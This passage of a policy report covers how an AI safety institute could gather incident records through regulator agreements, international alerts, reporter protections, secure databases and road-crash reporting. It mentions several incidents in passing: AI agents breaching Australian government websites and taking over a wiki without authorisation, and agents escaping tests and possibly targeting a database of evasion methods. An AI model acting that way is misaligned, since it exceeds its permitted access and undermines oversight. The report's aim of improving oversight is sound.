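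OpenAI was unaware of the breach for about 58 of the 84 days, then knew about it for about 26 days without disclosing it. A contact list would not have shortened the first period. It might have shortened the second if OpenAI's staff did not know whom to tell, and it should have removed most of the five-day delay that followed within the Australian government. OpenAI later apologised for the delay in disclosure (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

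The ICO lists contacts by job title in its agreement with the NCSC and by name in its agreement with Ofcom. Job titles are safer because a named person may leave. But a reorganisation can abolish a post, so a shared mailbox is more important than either.

The agreement needs a sentence on freedom of information requests. The ICO and Ofcom agree that the body that receives a request decides how to answer it, even if the record came from the other. The NCSC has stronger protection from disclosure because it is part of an intelligence agency. AISI could not promise a bank's regulator that protection, but it could promise to consult the regulator before answering.

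Under the rail agreement, disputes go first to the heads of the three bodies. If they cannot agree and the dispute affects an RAIB investigation, the RAIB's chief inspector decides. An act of Parliament gives the chief inspector this authority. An MoU could not give an AI institute the same authority, so if a regulator refused a request and its head upheld the refusal, the institute could rely only on its rights under the gateway.

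The parties to an agreement can easily overlook costs until a test needs thousands of model runs. The rail bodies share the cost of collecting, storing and testing physical evidence that more than one of them needs. An AI institute could go further and pay for a part-time post at a small regulator that has no one to sort its reports.

### The institutes' international agreements

The public accounts of AISI's agreements with foreign institutes do not mention incident records.

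| Agreement | What the parties plan to share | Incident records |
|---|---|---|
| UK–US, April 2024 | Information on all of the institutes' activities | Not mentioned |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Information on AI capabilities and risks, and good testing practice | Not mentioned |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | Information on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, with intelligence channels for "sensitive reporting" | Possibly included, but not named |

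The American agreement is worded broadly enough that it could cover incidents, but the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) requires sharing to comply with national laws and contracts. If a developer gave AISI an incident report under a confidentiality agreement, AISI would need the developer's permission to send it to the US government.

The UK's agreement with Australia is mainly about testing. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) also lists joint research and work through the international network of institutes, and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds staff exchanges. Ministers were due to sign the agreement on 25 May, 24 days before the OpenAI model got into the Medicare portal. Neither summary describes an obligation that would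 have required AISI to warn Australia if AISI had heard about the breach first.

The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) comes closest to covering incidents. It promises better information sharing, using the secure channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports, but staff who study medical or financial AI may not have the clearance to use them.

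Political support for agreements like these can also disappear quickly. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, and it took 17 days to restore access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The 2024 agreement was little help, because its published summary promises cooperation between the institutes but no access to models.

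### Exchanging incident data within 48 hours

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a much firmer arrangement, a rapid response network of national institutes whose members would include the UK, US, EU, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and China. If an AI system caused harm in more than one country, members would have to share their data on it within 24 to 48 hours. Governments would also sign incident notification agreements, similar to nuclear hotlines, that would oblige them to respond as far as their own laws allow.

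The argument rests on the case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in December 2025 began producing thousands of sexualised images of real people an hour, including some of children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Ofcom opened an investigation and French authorities raided offices in Paris, each acting on its own timetable. xAI then restricted the images only in countries where they were illegal.

The Grok case is a weak argument for a data exchange, though, because everyone could already see what was happening. The problem was that governments had no common response. The Australian breach supports the proposal better. If another country's institute had learned of the breach in August, a 48-hour rule could have required it to notify Services Australia weeks before OpenAI did.

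AISI has no right to UK incident records, so a promise to share them abroad within two days would cover only those that companies had volunteered and agreed to release. Binding commitments would need a treaty or matching national laws, which take longer than an MoU. China's membership would also be a difficulty because the UK plans to limit sharing under its cybersecurity bill to European partners and the Five Eyes.

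A smaller step would be to exchange a short alert within 48 hours that gives the model version, the type of failure and a contact, without naming the victim. The full record could follow once the original regulator consented. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers options for AISI and the EU's AI Office ranging from a common incident registry to simply telling each other about reports. It suggests that the two bodies separately monitor highly sensitive incidents, such as cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That would protect secrets, but it could prevent the bodies from sharing incidents like the Hugging Face breach, in which a fast warning would have been most useful.

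AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, so the details may come up soon. The standards could set a time limit for alerts between institutes as well as one for companies.

### Choosing the first partners

An institute should start with two or three regulators and add others once the routine works. The UK government already has a useful list of candidates. In DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), published in January, ministers asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on progress every year. They chose the sectors where they thought AI had the most potential, which are not the same as the sectors where it does the most damage. The list includes Natural England, a conservation body, but leaves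 out Ofcom, which investigated Grok.

An institute can narrow the list of regulators by asking whether each one already receives incident reports, whether an AI failure in its field could seriously hurt people, and whether it has someone available to answer inquiries. The regulator's AI plan may help answer all three questions. If the plan discusses new AI products at length but never mentions incidents, the regulator may have no records to share.

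On that basis, the best first partner is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. BSIR's *Reporting adverse incidents involving medical devices* explains that anyone, including clinicians, may report an incident to the MHRA, and that a misdiagnosis caused by a faulty device counts as one. Under MHRA guidance, manufacturers should also report certain user errors, for example when a device's design or instructions made it hard to use safely. That could include a nurse misreading a confusing AI alert.

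The MHRA supervises the product, but the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects the English hospitals that use it. Under their own agreement (CQC, 2017), the two share information when public safety is at stake and tell each other before making relevant public statements, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. AISI could sign an agreement with the MHRA first and ask it to bring in the CQC when a ward's procedures seemed to have contributed to an incident.

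The ICO would be a good second choice because it covers every sector, has some discretion to share in the public interest, and already works with a technical body. The FCA should be third. Banks use the same general-purpose models as hospitals, so the FCA's reports would show whether a fault had spread, but section 348 makes sharing legally risky until the gateway takes effect.

### An invented example: a missing allergy

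Suppose a British hospital uses an AI tool that reads a patient's whole record and recommends drugs. Suppose also that the gateway is in force, and that the institute, the MHRA and the FCA have signed agreements on the terms suggested above.

| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | Hospital | A patient has a severe allergic reaction to an antibiotic the tool recommended. Staff stabilise her. |
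| 11:00 | Hospital | A pharmacist finds the allergy on page 74 of her record. The ward stops using the tool and saves the record, the recommendation and the software version. |
| 13:00 | Hospital | Staff report the event to the MHRA and tick the box for suspected AI involvement. |
| 16:00 | MHRA | The duty officer replaces the patient's name with a code, sends the report to the institute's shared mailbox and phones to say it is there. |
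| 17:00 | Institute | Staff acknowledge it and ask which model the tool uses. |
| 19:00 | MHRA | The supplier says it switched to a new version of a general-purpose model nine days ago. The MHRA tells it to keep its logs. |
| Wednesday 09:00 | Institute | Staff finish testing both versions on 60 invented records with an allergy near the end. The old version misses two allergies and the new one misses 41. |
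| 12:00 | Institute and MHRA | They hold one call with the supplier and the developer, which confirms that it changed how the model handles long documents. |
| 14:00 | MHRA | It warns every hospital that uses the tool, and consents in writing to a warning for other sectors. |
| 15:00 | Institute | It sends the FCA and other partners one page naming the model version, the fault and a simple test. |
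| Thursday 09:00 | FCA | It forwards the warning to banks. One finds that the model has been leaving out debts listed late in long loan files. |
| Following week | Institute | It sends the MHRA its test results and tells it about the bank's finding, with the FCA's consent. |

The time limits make a large difference here. Under the statutory limit alone, the MHRA could have sent its copy as late as Thursday, after the FCA had warned the banks. The institute also needed the MHRA's consent to name the model, because naming it identifies the developer. The banks would have had to wait a week if the MHRA had taken that long to reply.

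The MHRA could reasonably have warned hospitals on Tuesday evening, before the tests, because another patient could have received the wrong drug overnight. But it had only one report then, and a false alarm would have made busy wards abandon a tool that might be preventing other mistakes. The agreement should leave the decision about when to warn hospitals to the MHRA and never make it wait for the institute's analysis.

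The institute in this example could compare the two versions only because the developer had kept the old one available. Developers often withdraw old versions, so an institute's voluntary testing agreements could include a promise by the developer to keep the previous version available for a few months.

### How many staff the institute needs

If 12 regulators each send 25 reports a month, reading all 300 at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. If 5% of the reports need 40 hours of analysis each, those 15 cases add 600 hours. One person has about 130 working hours a month after leave, training and meetings, so 700 hours is the work of five or six people.

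| Assumption | Hours reading | Hours of analysis | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 600 | 5.4 |
| 10% of reports need analysis | 100 | 1,200 | 10.0 |
| Each report takes an hour to read | 300 | 600 | 6.9 |
| Three regulators instead of 12 | 25 | 150 | 1.3 |

The share of reports that need analysis affects staffing far more than reading time does. Software that summarised reports could halve the reading time but would save less than half a staff post. An institute that analysed every puzzling case would soon have no time for the serious ones, so it needs clear criteria for choosing which cases to analyse.

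These figures leave out nights and weekends. A month has about 730 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times would take between five and six more staff. An on-call phone rota would be much cheaper and probably good enough, since few cases would be as urgent as the missing allergy. With three first partners, two people could do the ordinary work, but they are too few to cover the rota for long, so the institute could borrow cover from its security team.

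Regulators would have less to do. If checking and sending each report took ten minutes, 25 reports a month would take about four hours. Requests for further records would add to that, so the institute should make them selectively.

### How agreements fail

An agreement can stop working without anyone cancelling it. The most obvious sign is that no reports arrive, either because there were no incidents or because the official who used to send them has moved to another job. A monthly "nil return", a one-line message confirming that the regulator received no relevant reports, would distinguish the two. If a regulator sends nil returns for a year while newspapers describe AI failures in its field, its incident reporting form probably does not ask about AI.

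Regulators sometimes send reports that nobody can use, such as scanned pages or codes without the text that explains them. The institute would notice that each report takes longer to read, and in the staffing example the added time could require more than one extra post. Fixing the regulator's form is better than repeatedly correcting the reports it produces, and the institute may have to lend someone to do it.

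Contact details and review dates also go out of date. In June 2026, Healthcare Inspectorate Wales' *How we will work and share information* still gave April 2020 as the review date for its agreement with the MHRA. The rail agreement was due for review within five years, but the page from RAIB (2020) showed no update in August 2026. The pages may be out of date, or the reviews may have found nothing to change, but an official with an urgent report would still have reason to doubt that the phone numbers worked. Sending a test message every three months would be a quick way to check.

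Replacing an old agreement can take years. According to DAC Beachcroft, a 2018 review said that a 2006 protocol on investigating deaths in healthcare needed updating, but its replacement appeared only in December 2024. The UK government's *Investigating healthcare incidents where suspected criminal activity may have contributed to death* (2024) lists police chiefs, prosecutors, the health service and many professional regulators among the signatories. Getting so many bodies to agree probably caused some of the delay. An AI institute with 12 partners should therefore sign a separate short agreement with each partner and attach the same annexes to all 12 agreements.

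An annual public statement would make neglect of the agreement harder to hide. Under an agreement between the ICO and the UK government, they meet every 12 months to review progress, and the government publishes an annual statement on how it protects people's data. A similar statement on incident records could give the number of reports sent, the median delay, and the numbers of requests refused and findings returned.

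Whether an agreement survives may depend on how much feedback the institute gives regulators. If a regulator sends 300 reports a year and hears nothing back, its staff will reasonably treat reporting as paperwork and do it last. The institute should acknowledge every report and send each regulator a page every month on what it has found, including faults reported in other sectors that might affect the firms that regulator oversees. In a month with no findings, it could at least tell the regulator which reports were most useful and which details were missing.

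## Protecting those who report and limiting how the data are used

An agreement can get a report to the institute within hours, but the report is of little use if the company's lawyers have removed everything that might embarrass it. A company that expects its report to reach an enforcer or a court has good reason to write less down. But if the law protects reports too much, a reckless company may escape the consequences. The best compromise is to protect what people say in a report and leave the underlying facts, such as logs and software versions, open to regulators and courts.

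### Five legal tools

A use limitation restricts what a recipient may do with a report, so a regulator that finds other evidence can still fine the company. A safe harbour protects the company from the fine, however strong the evidence is.

| Tool | Typical rule | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Use limitation | Nobody may use the report as evidence against whoever made it | The company's own logs and emails |
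| Safe harbour | A regulator may not fine a company for an honest mistake that it reports and fixes | Victims' lawsuits, and reckless conduct |
| Freedom-of-information exemption | The institute must refuse public requests for identifiable reports | Court orders and leaks |
| Anonymised onward disclosure | The institute removes names before it shares a lesson | Cases so unusual that readers can guess the company |
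| Offences for misuse | Staff who wrongly disclose or use a report commit a crime | Theft by hackers, and misuse abroad |

If another law forbids a UK public body to disclose information, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts that information from release, without any weighing of the public interest. This gives companies more certainty than the exemption for commercial secrets, which officials have to argue case by case.

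Removing names hides the source of a report less well in AI than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few companies that build the most capable models. If a report described an agent escaping from a hacking test in July 2026, a reader could narrow the source to a handful of companies even with every name deleted.

### Nine American reporting systems

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews incident reporting in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It compares the systems on seven dimensions:

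- the policy goal, which is either learning or accountability;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether the incidents concern safety, rights or security;
- how far the risk has materialised, from a hazard to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- whether the reporter is named, known only to the recipient, or anonymous;
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing the company or punishing it.

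The first choice, whether a reporting system is for learning or accountability, constrains most of the others. Few systems pursue both, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to a body they fear will fine them. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, and bodies without enforcement powers usually run the non-punitive ones. An AI safety institute fits the non-punitive group, although many of its records would come from the mandatory systems.

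Wei and Heim find that mandates mostly cover severe harm, and that voluntary channels are needed for near misses and other events outside a mandate. Mandates can improve behaviour as well as supply data. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the encryption key had also been stolen. In states that removed the exemption for such cases, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies would probably interpret a loosely worded safe harbour just as broadly.

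Fear of exposure is one of the main reasons individuals do not report, and it persists even in anonymous systems. Anonymous reports are also harder to check and follow up. In most mandatory systems, the recipient therefore knows which company is reporting. An AI institute would need to know too, so that it can request the logs. It should offer companies confidentiality and reserve anonymity for individuals, such as an engineer who reports an employer.

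The review also cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of litigation. The survey recorded what physicians expected to do, so it does not show how many more reports a hospital would receive.

### European aviation

Regulation 376/2014, the European Union's law on aviation incidents, combines compulsory reporting with limits on blame. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and certain other staff must report listed events within 72 hours of learning of them, usually to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. Anyone can report other dangers voluntarily. National authorities store the reports without personal details and copy them to the European Central Repository within 30 days.

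| Who wants the information | What they can get |
|---|---|
| Aviation regulators and accident investigators in the EU | Full online access |
| Airlines, manufacturers, researchers and foreign aviation authorities | Answers to approved requests. Information unrelated to their own field comes without identifying details, unless they justify in writing why they need more |
| Individual pilots, controllers and engineers | Answers about their own equipment, operations or field |
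| The public and the press | Yearly national safety reviews, and any anonymised reports that a country chooses to publish |

Nobody may use the information to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. Subject to national criminal law, governments must not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach they know about only because someone reported it. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report. These protections do not apply to wilful misconduct, or to a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

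The protections against punishment cover individuals but not companies. Authorities can still take any action that safety requires, which could include grounding an airline's aircraft. Britain has kept the confidentiality rule since leaving the EU, and its version of *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) binds the Civil Aviation Authority. Parliament would therefore have a precedent in UK law for a similar rule on AI.

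Reporting rose after the law took effect. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), the repository received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, a larger increase than growth in air traffic would explain. But besides protecting reporters, the law widened the duty to report, standardised forms and required voluntary channels. Most countries do not separate voluntary from mandatory reports in their databases, so it is hard to tell how many people reported because they felt safe.

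EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, monitors reporting rates as a sign of safety culture, but a rise in reports could equally mean more dangerous events. More reports do not guarantee useful analysis either. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) found that only about 60% of records from 2023 and 2024 had a risk score, and many of those scores were marked "pending".

Denmark provides stronger evidence. In 2001 it passed a law that made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, kept reports confidential and protected people who reported within 72 hours. Reports to Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The danger can't have risen that much, so controllers must have begun reporting events they had previously kept to themselves. But the law introduced a penalty for failing to report at the same time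 as it protected those who did, so it is unclear from the figures how much each contributed to the increase.

Legal protections also need a body to enforce them. The European Commission found that only seven EU countries had any arrangement between their aviation authorities and courts on how to treat incident data. According to EU Monitor, the Commission later identified 11 countries that had failed to designate a body to protect people who report incidents, and opened infringement cases. An AI law should name this body in its text rather than leave the choice to ministers.

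### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting system in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA soon handed the system, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

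A pilot sends NASA a description of the event, with contact details on a separate strip. Analysts may call the pilot with questions. They then remove identifying details from the report and return the strip, stamped with the date, so that NASA no longer holds the pilot's name. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish the pilot. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, which NASA refers to the appropriate authorities.

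The pilot also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the breach from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the breach was unintentional;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in breach of the rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days.

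The stamped strip provides that proof. Many pilots presumably file reports to protect themselves, but their reports can still describe a confusing runway sign accurately.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim, and roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. It has also identified hazards that other sources missed. The volume of reports shows that people will use a protected channel heavily, but the United States has no similar system without protection to compare it with.

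The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted operator were evidently not enough to persuade companies that reporting was worth the effort.

An AI institute would face the same difficulty, because it mainly needs reports from companies. The FAA can remove a pilot's fear of losing a licence, but an AI developer is more likely to fear lawsuits, bad publicity and rivals, and no regulator can remove all three fears. There is fairly good evidence that protection makes individuals report more, but it is still an assumption that AI companies would respond the same way.

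### England's health safety investigators

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients in England without assigning blame. Since October 2023, under the Health and Care Act 2022, it has had the power to compel people to provide information and a duty to keep that information confidential. This combination would suit an AI institute with access to information notices.

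The Act prohibits HSSIB from disclosing "protected material", which broadly means anything it holds for an investigation that is not already lawfully public. This includes interview notes, documents and equipment. Staff who knowingly or recklessly disclose protected material without a legal ground commit an offence. Courts generally cannot use HSSIB's published reports to decide who is liable.

The prohibition covers HSSIB's copies of a hospital's records but not the originals, so patients, police and coroners can still seek those from the hospital. HSSIB may also disclose material when necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety.

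Anyone else who wants protected material, including a coroner, must apply to the High Court. A judge can order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh the risks that people will be less willing to help investigators and that healthcare will become less safe as a result.

Suppose a nurse tells an investigator that she had stopped reading a chatbot's alerts because most of them were wrong. The patient's family wants the investigator's notes of the interview for a lawsuit. A judge might well refuse to order their release, because the family can obtain the chatbot's logs from the hospital and question the nurse in court. The family would have a stronger claim to the notes if the nurse had died and the hospital had lost the logs.

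No published study appears to have measured whether NHS staff speak more freely because of these rules. A comparison should be possible, since HSSIB's predecessor ran similar investigations from 2017 without the same statutory protection. HSSIB's independence is also in some doubt, because a review for the government by Penny Dash recommended in July 2025 that its work move into a separate branch of the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can take action against them. Staff may be less open with investigators who work for that organisation.

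### How liability discourages record-keeping

Protecting reports achieves little if companies never write the facts down. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that product liability gives them a reason not to. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database in the hope that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but eight years later that has largely not happened.

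He argues that an incident record documents a harm, which a plaintiff needs in order to sue. The plaintiff's lawyer can demand that record during litigation. The threat has grown as courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar suits were pending.

Wei and Heim cite cybersecurity research suggesting that companies that fear litigation may deliberately keep less documentation. It is hard to measure how often this happens in AI, because a missing record leaves little trace. But companies that expect to pay for harm also have more reason to prevent it, so abolishing liability would be a poor way to get better records.

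McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it would not help an institute much if the lawyers then treated the original accounts as privileged. McGregor also notes that many companies already keep "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints. An information notice should therefore list bug reports and complaints by name, so that a company cannot answer that it keeps no "incident" records.

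He recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, because officials and companies are already used to sharing information about them. That would be politically easier, and it would cover the Hugging Face breach. But it would leave out cases like the hospital chatbot's, in which nobody attacked anything. Governments could start with security as long as the law let them add other kinds of incidents later without a new act.

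### Staff and outside researchers

Employees may know about an incident their company has decided not to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear protections for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators. California's SB 53 now protects some employees of the largest developers from retaliation.

British law protects workers who disclose wrongdoing to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator, if they meet certain conditions. Ministers could add the institute to the list of prescribed persons by order, without waiting for a new AI act. The protection would be incomplete because many near misses involve no wrongdoing. An access law should protect any honest report of an AI incident or near miss.

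Outside researchers found the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. They need a different kind of protection, because probing a company's systems may break its terms of use. A safe harbour could stop the company from suing them or closing their accounts if they acted in good faith, avoided harm and promptly told the company what they had found.

### Victims' right to know

Confidentiality can be hard on victims, as a case about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 shows. After the aircraft was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Dutch broadcasters asked what the authorities had known about the danger. The minister responsible found three relevant reports in the national database but refused to release them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2024) that neither the public nor the media had a right to such information in any form.

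The court considered this proportionate because there were other ways to learn the facts. Countries may publish anonymised reports, courts and authorities can release some records from accident investigations, and investigators may inform victims and their families. Investigators must also publish a final report on every accident they examine.

AI has no such system of independent investigations, so a ban as strict as the EU's would leave victims with much less information. An AI law should still let them obtain the original logs through the courts. It should also require the institute to publish its findings on any incident involving a death, even if it withholds the interviews. Families would have other sources of information too, since English hospitals must already tell patients about serious safety incidents.

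### Regulators' need for evidence

The protection should cover only the report, so that a regulator can still punish a dangerous company even when the best evidence is in a report it may not use. The regulator can demand the logs with its own powers, and it can use the institute's tests of a model, because those results do not depend on what anyone disclosed.

A use limitation that binds only the institute will not reassure a company that must report to its regulator first. A bank reporting a chatbot failure to the FCA, for example, will worry about what the FCA does with the report, whatever AISI promises about its own copy. The limit has to apply to the regulator too, as CIRCIA's does for reports of cyberattacks. Regulators would then lose some easy cases, which is a real drawback because research on data breaches suggests that accountability can reduce harm.

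### Companies that report to escape punishment

Companies can misuse a safe harbour, as Southwest Airlines did. The FAA runs a separate voluntary disclosure programme in which airlines can avoid fines by reporting their own breaches and fixing them. In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for more than a week after discovering the problem, and an FAA supervisor knew. The FAA accepted the disclosure and closed the case. It proposed a fine of $10.2 million only after its own inspectors complained and Congress took an interest, and it later settled for $7.5 million.

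The FAA's main failure was to treat the disclosure as the end of the matter. A safe harbour for AI should depend on what the company does after reporting, and someone other than the official who deals with the company every day should check those actions. The clauses below would establish both requirements and accompany the gateway clause suggested earlier.

> (1) No court, tribunal or regulator may use an incident report as evidence against the person who made it, unless the High Court orders otherwise.
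>
> (2) Subsection (1) does not protect logs, messages or other records that exist independently of the report.
>
> (3) A regulator must not fine a company for an unintentional breach that the company reported within 72 hours of discovering it, if the company preserves its records and stops or corrects the dangerous use without delay.
>
> (4) Subsection (3) does not apply if the regulator already knew of the breach, if the company left out an important fact, or if its managers knew of the risk and ignored it.
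>
> (5) The High Court may make an order under subsection (1) only if the interests of justice outweigh the likely harm to future reporting and to safety.
>
> (6) A person who knowingly or recklessly discloses or uses a report in breach of this Act commits an offence.

Under subsection (2), a company could not protect an embarrassing email by attaching it to a report. Subsection (3) would have excluded Southwest because it went on flying the aircraft. Subsection (4) would stop a company from waiting to report until it expects exposure anyway, but regulators would need to keep dated records of what they knew.

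These clauses leave victims free to sue. They do not help a company that fails to notice an incident for months, except that its 72-hour period starts only when it discovers the incident. That could reward companies for not looking for incidents, so the safe harbour should cover only those that carry out reasonable monitoring. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours first, and Parliament could make this one expire after three years unless MPs renew it. If the institute itself took part in an incident, another body should decide whether the protection applies.

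### The security of a pooled database

A database of AI incidents would be valuable to attackers. It could contain prompts that defeat safety filters, faults that developers have not yet fixed, the names of organisations with weak monitoring, and patients' conversations. A hostile government could also learn which of its own operations had escaped notice.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, suffered this kind of theft. It disclosed in 2015 that an intruder had read 185 non-public entries in its software bug database, 53 of them about severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had fixed all but 10 of those vulnerabilities before the intruder saw them. It believed that the intruder had used the stolen information to attack Firefox users.

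An institute can limit the damage from a breach by splitting its records between separate systems. One would hold the case files, with codes in place of company names, and a second would hold the key to the codes. A third, with no internet connection, would hold working attack methods and details of unfixed faults. An intruder who got into the first system would learn what had gone wrong but not which company was involved, though in some cases they could guess correctly.

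Storing encryption keys separately from the data helped CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, when hackers got into one of its systems in January 2024. The system contained security assessments of chemical plants, but CISA had encrypted the files and the hackers did not have access to the keys. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data.

The disadvantage is that this slows access. In the invented case of the missing allergy, staff needed the name of the model within hours. The officer on duty should therefore be able to look up a name quickly, and the system should automatically record who looked it up and why. European aviation authorities already record every outside request to their repository and how they responded, and they do not let airlines or researchers search it directly.

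Collecting less data also reduces the risk, which is another reason to inspect the most sensitive conversations on the company's premises instead of copying them. The European Commission found that personal data occasionally got into the aviation repository through human error, despite the rule against it, so software should check incoming reports for names before staff save them.

Deciding when to delete records is harder, because an old record may become useful when a similar fault appears years later. The institute could keep the basic fields indefinitely and delete full conversations two years after closing a case, unless a named official gives a reason to keep them. It could delete a working attack method sooner, once the developer has fixed the fault and staff have recorded in general terms how the attack worked. Deletion must include backups and any copies that other regulators hold,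 because attackers could target those instead.

The institute should also keep the database off any network on which it tests AI agents. After the Hugging Face breach and AISI's own testing incident, it cannot assume that agents will stay inside a test. The database would be an obvious target for an agent that got out, because it records how earlier models got round their restrictions.

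## Checking whether the access works

An institute may see only a fraction of incidents even after its country has passed the laws, signed the agreements and secured the database. It cannot detect this by counting the reports it receives, because the count leaves out unreported incidents, so it has to compare its records with other evidence. American road safety offers the best practical lessons, because a regulator there has required reports on one kind of AI since 2021.

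### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires reports of crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance systems. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver stays alert. NHTSA's order binds only the companies it names, currently 106. These include operators of automated vehicles as well as manufacturers, so in AI terms the order covers some deployers as well as developers.

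The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Five days | Five days |
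| Vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, and a news story or an unverified complaint counts as notice. A company therefore can't delay reporting by saying it is still investigating. The penalty for late, incomplete or untruthful reports is up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

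Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency's staff often did not follow up for several days, so the one-day deadline made companies keep people on call at weekends for little benefit. The 2025 amendment also introduced the $1,000 threshold, cut the number of fields and ended most cases of several companies reporting the same crash.

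It also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies that had no crashes to declare. An AI institute should require such reports, because a company that had overlooked an incident would then be signing a false statement.

NHTSA has kept the order unchanged since then. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA said it planned to turn the order into a regulation but declined to add near misses, mileage or independent verification. It argued that verification would delay reports it needs while the evidence is fresh. That is a good reason to accept first reports without verifying them, but NHTSA could still check a sample later.

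NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates. About 5,400 would be first reports on automated driving and 3,700 on driver assistance. At two hours per report, the average company would spend about 175 hours a year on reporting. These are forecasts, though NHTSA says the figure for driver assistance matches what it has received so far.

### Defects in the crash data

Counting reports can overstate the number of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled 3,773 filings on automated driving, covering crashes up to August 2026. Of these, 437 were outdated versions of other filings, and 363 repeated a crash already in the data. Another 305 concerned parking lots or crashes in which the system was not confirmed to be on. Removing these left 2,668 distinct crashes. NHTSA's incident reference number identified nearly all the repeats, which is a good reason to include a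 similar number on AI incident forms.

The written accounts sometimes omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. Jang found that at least 18 of 241 accounts of crashes with injuries did not mention the injury, and at least 20 of 112 accounts of crashes in which an airbag deployed did not mention the deployment. Readers can find these missing facts in the reports' codes. Medical device reports often have the opposite problem, with errors in the codes that the text corrects.

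The accounts also tend to favour the company that wrote them. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. A language model that read only the companies' accounts reached the same conclusion in seven of them. An institute that used AI to summarise thousands of reports could easily pick up the same bias.

Companies also code the same fact differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "None" in data from 2021 to 2024 returned 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. A researcher could wrongly conclude that Cruise had no driverless crashes.

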